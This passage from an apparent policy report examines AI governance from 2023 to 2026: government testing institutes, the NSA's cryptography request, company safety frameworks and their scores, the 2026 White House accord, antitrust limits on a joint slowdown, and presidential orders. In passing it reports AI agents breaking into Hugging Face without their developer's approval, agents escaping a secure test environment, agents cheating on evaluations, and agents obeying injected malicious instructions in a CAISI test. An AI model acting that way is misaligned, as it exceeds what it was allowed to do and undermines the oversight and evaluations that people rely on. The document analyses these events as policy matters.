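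The signatories of the 2023 letters tried something similar to this, with the aim of protecting humanity. At Bletchley, governments accepted much of their description of the threat, but the measures that followed, such as testing institutes, scientific reports and voluntary promises, were mostly ordinary. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that abstract threats meet little resistance because nobody has direct experience that contradicts them. AI policy in 2023 supports this only for declarations of a threat, which were easy to make. It was harder to get anyone to halt a training run.

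One reason may be that governments used the word "safety" differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analysed official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. It scored how often pairs of terms appeared within 15 words of each other, where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always together. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU (0.52), "robustness" in the United States (0.38) and "stability" in China (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that each government turned the supposed emergency into its own routine work: product certification in Europe, risk management in America and content control in China. The American texts included Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked, so the American result may be out of date.

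American leaders have found it easier to take exceptional measures when the threat is a rival state. *High vs. Low AGI* counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful case of securitization. Members of both parties say the country is in an AI race with China, but ArcaMax reports that they use this to justify very different positions. One Republican, Andy Barr, cited China's new coal-fired power plants as a reason to think America was about to lose the race.

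In 2026, framing AI as a security issue clearly strengthened some government action. An administration that disliked talk of "safety" still restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, was pushing for broad access to AI models. The agency was already using versions of Mythos, even though the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over limits on military use.

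But the same framing narrowed what officials worried about. The Hugging Face break-in was a loss-of-control incident, since agents attacked a company without their developer's approval, yet the House Science Committee filed it as an "AI Agent Cyber Incident". In August OpenAI and Anthropic joined an open letter urging action on cyber defence, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The letter of March 2023 had called on the laboratories themselves to stop. Better cyber defences would help against attacks by people or AI agents, but they would not help a developer find out why its agents attacked anyone. However, OpenAI's proposals in September did include monitoring for misaligned behaviour and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

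### The cryptography request

Encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages, is secure because certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on these problems. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

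The *New York Times* reported on 3 December, citing people familiar with the request, that the NSA had then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. VandeHei wrote three days later that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

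The public warnings were confusing. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed the call to upgrade encryption (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026), and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

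Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint answer on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and moving their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

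Officials feared that China might steal the work, a serious objection because a mathematical method can't be taken back once it leaks. The companies' argument is stronger for finding flaws than for developing working attacks, and continuing the search while restricting the results seems a reasonable compromise. It is also fairly close to the NSA's reported preference for a small team. Who decides is still in dispute. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret, and the companies have their own reasons to keep working.

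In securitization theory, a public declaration comes first and exceptional measures follow. Here the request came weeks before the warning and went to a handful of companies. This let the government act on unreleased research, which American law on frontier AI barely covers, but gave legislators and the public no say. VandeHei, who considers the government's handling smart and proactive, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government restrains frontier AI more than its published rules suggest. Outsiders can't tell whether the government's reviewers look for models that might escape their operators' control, or only for those that would help a hacker or a weapons builder.

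## Government institutes that test AI models

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a public body to test frontier models. These are now the AI Security Institute in London and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. No national law in either country requires companies to give these bodies access to their models.

### How the testing works

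Before testing a model, an institute signs an agreement with the developer to get access. This is usually a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what each side intends to do but is not normally enforceable in court. The American agreements let CAISI test a model before and after it becomes available to the public, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

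Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with reduced or no safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. An ordinary version would probably refuse to explain how to make a virus more infectious, so testers would not learn whether it could. They need to know because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safeguards, and because anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away.

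The testers then give the model tasks. In a cyber test, they might ask it to find and exploit a hidden flaw in a program. For comparison, they give the same tasks to older models and sometimes to human experts. Some questions about weapons are secret, so the CAISI agreements allow testing on classified systems. In other tests, the testers attack the safeguards on the version that customers will use.

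A poor score doesn't prove that a model is harmless, because the model might score higher with better tools or more attempts. High scores can also mislead because AI agents sometimes cheat on evaluations, a problem CAISI's own researchers have published on.

The institutes give their results to the developer, which can fix a weakness before release and may describe it in the system card, the technical document it publishes with a model. In the United States, specialists from other agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees only what the institute or the developer publishes.

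The institute cannot delay a release itself, even if the results are bad. The developer may choose to wait, or ministers may use some other power, as American officials did with export controls in June 2026.

### Three changes of name

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, building on a task force from earlier that year. The Biden administration announced an American institute of the same name that week and put it inside NIST. The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

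In February 2025, just after the Paris summit, British ministers renamed their institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Its tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

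The institutes' testing changed less than their names. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with CAISI who said it was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden. Its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment.

The Trump administration renamed the center again in autumn 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now directs evaluators to focus on "demonstrable risks", and its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. The examples don't include loss of control, which is odd given that an American company's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few months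 earlier.

The centre has also lost two leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director.

### Money and staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which raises CAISI's funding for 2026 to about $15 million and makes the British budget almost six times as large. By either comparison, Britain seems to spend between $80 million and $90 million a year. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, although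 nearly all the leading developers are American.

The funding gap between the British institute and CAISI will probably widen. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for its institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Bills in Congress would raise CAISI's budget, but none has passed.

Both institutes are tiny compared with the companies they test. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of CAISI's $10 million budget on compute and infrastructure in a little over two hours. An institute can't match a developer's own testing on that budget, but it can check the developer's claims, and it has access to secret information about weapons and hostile hackers that the companies don't have.

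### What the tests have found

In December 2024 the two institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14. Only o1 solved three of the challenges, all cryptography puzzles. These were far easier than breaking real encryption, but AI's abilities in cryptography would alarm the NSA a year and a half later.

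CAISI doesn't need a company's consent to test a model whose weights are public, and the leading Chinese developers publish their weights. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

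The centre's parent department wants American AI to dominate world markets, which is some reason to check the centre's comparisons for bias. But a gap of 94 to 8 is too large to be explained by small choices in the set-up, and it is useful to any business choosing a model. CAISI has since published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), it also worked with the British institute on a preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

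The British AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The new figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate. When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, few legislatures can pass a law before open models catch up.

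The British institute also finds weaknesses that developers acknowledge. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. This is decent evidence that the British testing is useful, but weaker evidence against CAISI, which may have given its findings to officials in classified form.

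### The international network

The two institutes also belong to a network that governments agreed to create at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States, did not join.

Members ran three joint tests by the summer of 2025. The first was a small trial on one of Meta's open-weight models. The second tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. It found that the safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the grades when one AI model marked another's answers. The third tested agents, including whether they leaked private information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

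These exercises mainly taught the members how to test in the same way. This is useful because two institutes can get different results from the same model just by wording the tasks differently or allowing it more attempts. But the exercises used models that anybody could download, and no joint test led to a decision about releasing a frontier model. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name as well, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

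### Consent and secrecy

Five companies had agreements with CAISI in 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May, and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is wide coverage for a voluntary scheme, but it leaves out Meta, one of the five developers with the most computing power. A company that expects a bad result can decline to join or hand over its model too late for thorough testing.

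The government also became more secretive. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new presidential order on AI. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA to build a classified benchmark. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

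Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He supported a role for the NSA but argued that published findings help outside researchers and American companies. The pause had at least one exception. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the news came out, and CAISI still published an assessment of it. In November, however, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The public may therefore know more about CAISI's ratings of Chinese models than of American ones.

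Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret, but not the rules of the testing programme. Publishing details of which model is best at breaking into power stations would help attackers, and companies could train their models on published test questions. The White House finished the details of voluntary cyber tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. An official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). More than a month later, the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

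Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, found that civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be working together, and that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the secrecy of the assessment work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that in late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to all AI models but would not name the companies in the programme.

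By November, CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI prominence and money.

### Access without power

Defenders of the voluntary system answer that an expert body with good access can achieve more than an inspector with a warrant but no specialists, who might receive a heavily guarded model and a pile of documents and miss a dangerous ability. CAISI gets unreleased models with the safeguards off because companies regard it as a partner. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a version of this case in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), calling CAISI's agreements an "early alert system" that checks companies' claims without licensing them.

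The British institute is the best evidence for this view. It has no regulatory powers either. But its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In late November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham soon cited the dangers in a call for international action, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

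CAISI had access but little influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the evaluations had little effect. The Wilson Center, which is much more favourable to the administration, also found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's evaluations when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

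Good access to models therefore isn't enough unless someone with power acts on the findings, and the access may not last. Developers cooperate easily when asked to fix a jailbreak before release, because the fix costs them little. Postponing a product worth billions of dollars is a much larger request, and no institute has publicly shown that it can persuade a developer to do so. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become inadequate as transparency gets more expensive for companies, so they propose that officials draft a contingency plan for mandatory testing now. This would preserve the cooperation that makes current tests informative and give the government a fallback if a company refuses.

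## Company promises in place of binding rules

Besides asking AI companies for access to their models, governments asked them between 2023 and 2026 to say publicly how they would behave, usually because no law yet required them to.

### How a promise is supposed to work

Courts do not enforce voluntary commitments, so compliance depends on other pressures. A company makes its promise in public, often beside a head of government, then publishes a safety framework that makes the promise specific. Journalists, researchers and employees compare the framework with what the company does, and a company that breaks its word should lose customers, staff or the goodwill of regulators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that companies often do respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring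 or their dealings with regulators.

A good framework centers on an if-then rule. The company chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of weapons expertise, and a measurable standard of protection, such as how well its safeguards withstand attack. If a model reaches the danger level, the protection must meet its standard. If the company can't achieve this, it pauses development or release. The company should also state in the framework how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the protection is sufficient.

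Company promises can fail in several ways. A promise may be too vague to break, or the company may hide the facts that would reveal a breach. Even when a breach is public, customers may not care enough to leave. Competition makes these problems worse, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole loss while its rivals carry on, and the danger barely falls.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

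On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI never did. The companies made eight promises. They would test models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They would also publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

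The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. They had no deadlines and were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. Each signatory promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The original 16 included Mistral from France, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Four more companies signed later, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

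### What the compliance studies found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. These zeros are hard to interpret, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

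The Seoul promise was easier to check, since a framework either exists or doesn't. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, found 12 published frameworks. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. (The study puts IBM and Samsung in neither group.)

The researchers then scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases like "may consider". The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process, with each of the four areas weighted equally. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

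These marks are low, but the standard is deliberately high, and industries with decades of accidents behind them have had longer to learn. The comparison with the companies' own competitors is more damaging, because a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. On governance it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent. Boards, auditors and risk officers are familiar institutions, so the companies could probably close much of that gap without new science.

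The weakest measures for treating risks were those against loss of control, with a median score of 6 per cent. For these, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on committing to look for unknown risks, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Ten scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, so an outsider could often learn who makes the decision but not what result would lead them to reject a model.

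The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed more than companies' frameworks. It covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, whistleblower protection and incidents, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute campaigns for slower AI development and organised the pause letter of March 2023, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care, but it published the evidence it gave the panel.

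| Company | Framework score (SaferAI) | Overall grade (Index, 2026) | Promises weakened, broken or never made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | Dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | Weakened or voided its pause pledge; dropped a programme for finding unknown risks |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Weakened or voided its pause pledge; made its danger levels vaguer |
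| Meta | 21% | D+ | Weakened or voided its pause pledge |
| xAI | 16% | F | Removed its capability thresholds; released Grok 4 without a model card |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | Signed at Seoul but published no framework |
| Mistral | No framework | F | Signed at Seoul but published no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | Did not sign at Seoul |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | Did not sign at Seoul |

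SaferAI's ratings and the Index rank the companies in roughly the same order, but they are not fully independent, because the Index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, because Meta's framework was slightly more explicit but Google DeepMind did better once the Index's panel counted its research and testing. SaferAI placed G42 third, with 24 per cent, and disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework.

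### What a score for documents can show

A score like SaferAI's measures whether a company's promises are specific enough for anyone to catch the company breaking them. Repeated scoring also shows whether promises are getting firmer or weaker. The score doesn't measure whether the company keeps its promises, so a careful company with a vague document will score badly, while a company with a detailed document may score well and ignore it. Like Franklin's scores for laws and policies, it also doesn't measure whether a provision works, so a company gets credit even for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

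OpenAI's record in 2026 illustrates the problem, because being ahead of its rivals gave little assurance of safety. The Index, using evidence up to early June, ranked the company first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes a New York Times report that staff had raised concerns about model security months earlier and that executives had pressed for faster testing. None of this appeared in a published framework. The Index's grade was not necessarily wrong, since OpenAI may well have tested more than its rivals did.

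### Kept, weakened and broken

Companies kept some of their promises. Twelve wrote safety frameworks that might not exist without the commitments made in Seoul, and several gave government institutes early access to their models. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with being unusually open in publishing the instructions that govern its models, OpenAI with reporting regularly on malicious users it has stopped, and Meta with paying outsiders to find flaws linked to catastrophic risk.

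xAI's case is the clearest breach. Its draft framework of February 2025 set numerical limits on dangerous abilities and promised outside testing of its safeguards. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests, and did so without a model card (a document reporting a model's test results), although it had promised to share such results. The final framework in August had no such limits, and it said only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

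Google DeepMind loosened its framework more subtly. One danger level had referred to a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, for example doubling its pace from 2020–2024 rates. The new version compares the pace with "historical rates", which is much harder to check. It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. If every company reasoned like that, each could justify matching the least careful one. The revision did extend the framework to cover manipulation and misalignment.

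Anthropic had the best-known pause pledge and removed it in February 2026, when it issued the third version of its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company published extensive reasons, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. Publishing reasons makes a retreat easier to judge but doesn't restore the protection the public lost. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made pausing depend on what competitors do.

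A company can still pause training without having pledged to do so. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time. But that pause came after a failure, whereas a safety framework is meant to stop work before one happens.

### Incidents and the accord of September 2026

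Companies' promises to tell the authorities about danger were mostly weak before the incidents of 2026. Anthropic had committed to notifying the US government when a model needed more than the company's standard protections. Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" to inform governments of some serious risks. xAI first promised to notify law enforcement immediately, then changed this to "may notify". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to promise to notify authorities when a model crossed a risk threshold.

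On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new set of promises, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *AISN #83*. Duball describes four promises: the companies will use controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, accept independent audits, and have an independent board committee review progress. None of the four covers reporting incidents to governments or the public.

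The accord does address real gaps. SaferAI had given seven of the 12 companies it rated zero for internal audit, and Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had each scored 10 per cent or less on having a board committee for risk. If those four create committees with the power to stop a release, the accord will have achieved something. But OpenAI already had such a committee when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a committee alone is not much protection.

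President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC comes closest to being able to enforce a public promise because it can sue companies that deceive consumers.

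### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If no company will pause alone, they could all agree to pause together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed the same day.

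Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competition law lets a company decide on its own to delay a product for six months. If four rivals agree on the same delay, customers have nowhere else to go, and the effect resembles an agreement to limit supply. The plaintiffs say the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they do not object to any company slowing down by itself.

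Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that an industry cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that people who believe this should take their case to Congress. AI companies could argue that their case is different because an unsafe model threatens people who never bought it, but an unsafe bridge also endangers people who didn't buy it.

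Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* relies on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway. They want an injunction and triple damages.

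The case looks weaker on whether there was an agreement at all. Several executives said that a slowdown would be wise, but that falls short of a deal about who slows, by how much and until when. The Future of Life Institute had complained that the companies' earlier calls for a pause did not define what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide. The joint work that OpenAI confirmed in mid-September was on a standards body, which would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed the body in July, modelling it on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Judges usually give rivals more freedom to set safety standards than to limit output, though a standard that happens to keep out small competitors can also be illegal.

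Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For instance, they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Existing law probably allows shared tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour. A joint halt to training is less likely to be allowed, and the government has shown no wish to permit one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shut out competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and exemptions from competition law.

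These suspicions are reasonable, since four dominant companies would profit from slowing everyone else. But the administration was also refusing to regulate, so there was no law to impose a pause on all companies equally. The companies had given up promising to pause alone, and a joint pause might have been illegal.

### Did promises help or delay the law?

Promises probably made some laws easier to write. Companies had already produced safety frameworks by the time California legislators and EU officials wanted to regulate frontier models, so it was hard to argue that the task was impossible. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give theirs to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as compliance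 deadlines approached, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement influenced them more than their original promises had.

Laws based on these promises also inherited their weaknesses. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep the framework vague. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. A law that copies those practices could make them the accepted standard before anyone has shown that they work.

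The case that company promises delayed legislation is strongest in Washington. In 2023, companies offered their promises as a stopgap until regulation came, but more than three years later Congress had still not passed it. The president, who opposes federal legislation, received another set of promises instead. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

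Still, Congress has often failed to pass technology laws when companies had made no voluntary promises, and the promises did not stop the EU or the states from regulating AI. OpenAI was asking for federal rules by September 2026, so its promises were not simply a way to avoid them. The more convincing criticism is that promises make it easier for governments to do nothing. Without the accord, Trump would have had to either propose a law after the Hugging Face break-in or defend not doing so.

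## Presidential orders in the United States

Without new legislation, a president can still do more than collect promises. Because the president runs the executive branch, he or she can order the Commerce Department to write a standard or the NSA to test a model. Congress has also given presidents standing powers over private firms, mostly for defence and trade, and a president can apply these to a new technology. The federal government can also refuse to buy a company's products, and it is a very large customer.

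A president cannot impose a new duty on companies without authority from the Constitution or a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither gave him that power. The government therefore often has to read an older law broadly to regulate AI companies.

A president can issue an order quickly because it needs no vote in Congress and, unlike an agency rule, no public comment period. A successor can revoke it just as quickly, but parts of it can survive if agencies have already turned them into more durable measures, such as regulations.

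### Biden's order and what outlived it

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, mostly with instructions to agencies on subjects such as immigration and civil rights. In a short passage on frontier models, Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans for training powerful general-purpose models, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because even a small biological model may be dangerous.

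The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry to judge whether the country can meet its defence needs. Critics doubted that a Korean War law written with steel and ammunition in mind was meant for routine reports on commercial software. The power also allowed the government only to collect information. If a company reported that its model had failed a safety test, the order gave the Commerce Department no way to stop the release.

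In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due in the order's first year. That is a good record for a bureaucracy, but the count is the government's own, and the completed actions were often reports, guides or proposals. To carry out the reporting duty, Commerce ran a pilot survey of companies and in September 2024 proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule.

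Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing Order 14110, and he did so on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, in a document that cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. The order had lasted 448 days. xAI's Grok 3 came out four weeks later and was probably the first released model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government therefore stopped requiring this information just as companies began to build the models the threshold was meant to cover.

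Revoking an order doesn't undo what agencies have already done under it. The federal reporting duty ended, but NIST's guide to managing the risks of generative AI stayed available, federal agencies kept the chief AI officers they had appointed, and the testing institute remained. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations may be its most durable part, because California's legislature used it in its own law.

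### The orders and plan of 2025

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025), the order directed officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered this goal, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, proposed more than 90 federal actions, according to CIO Dive. That day Trump also signed orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI, and stop agencies buying AI "infused with partisan bias".

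The plan was mostly about winning a race with other countries, but it also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks and that agencies prepare for AI incidents. It placed no duty on developers. In December 2025 Trump moved further away from regulation with an order against state AI laws.

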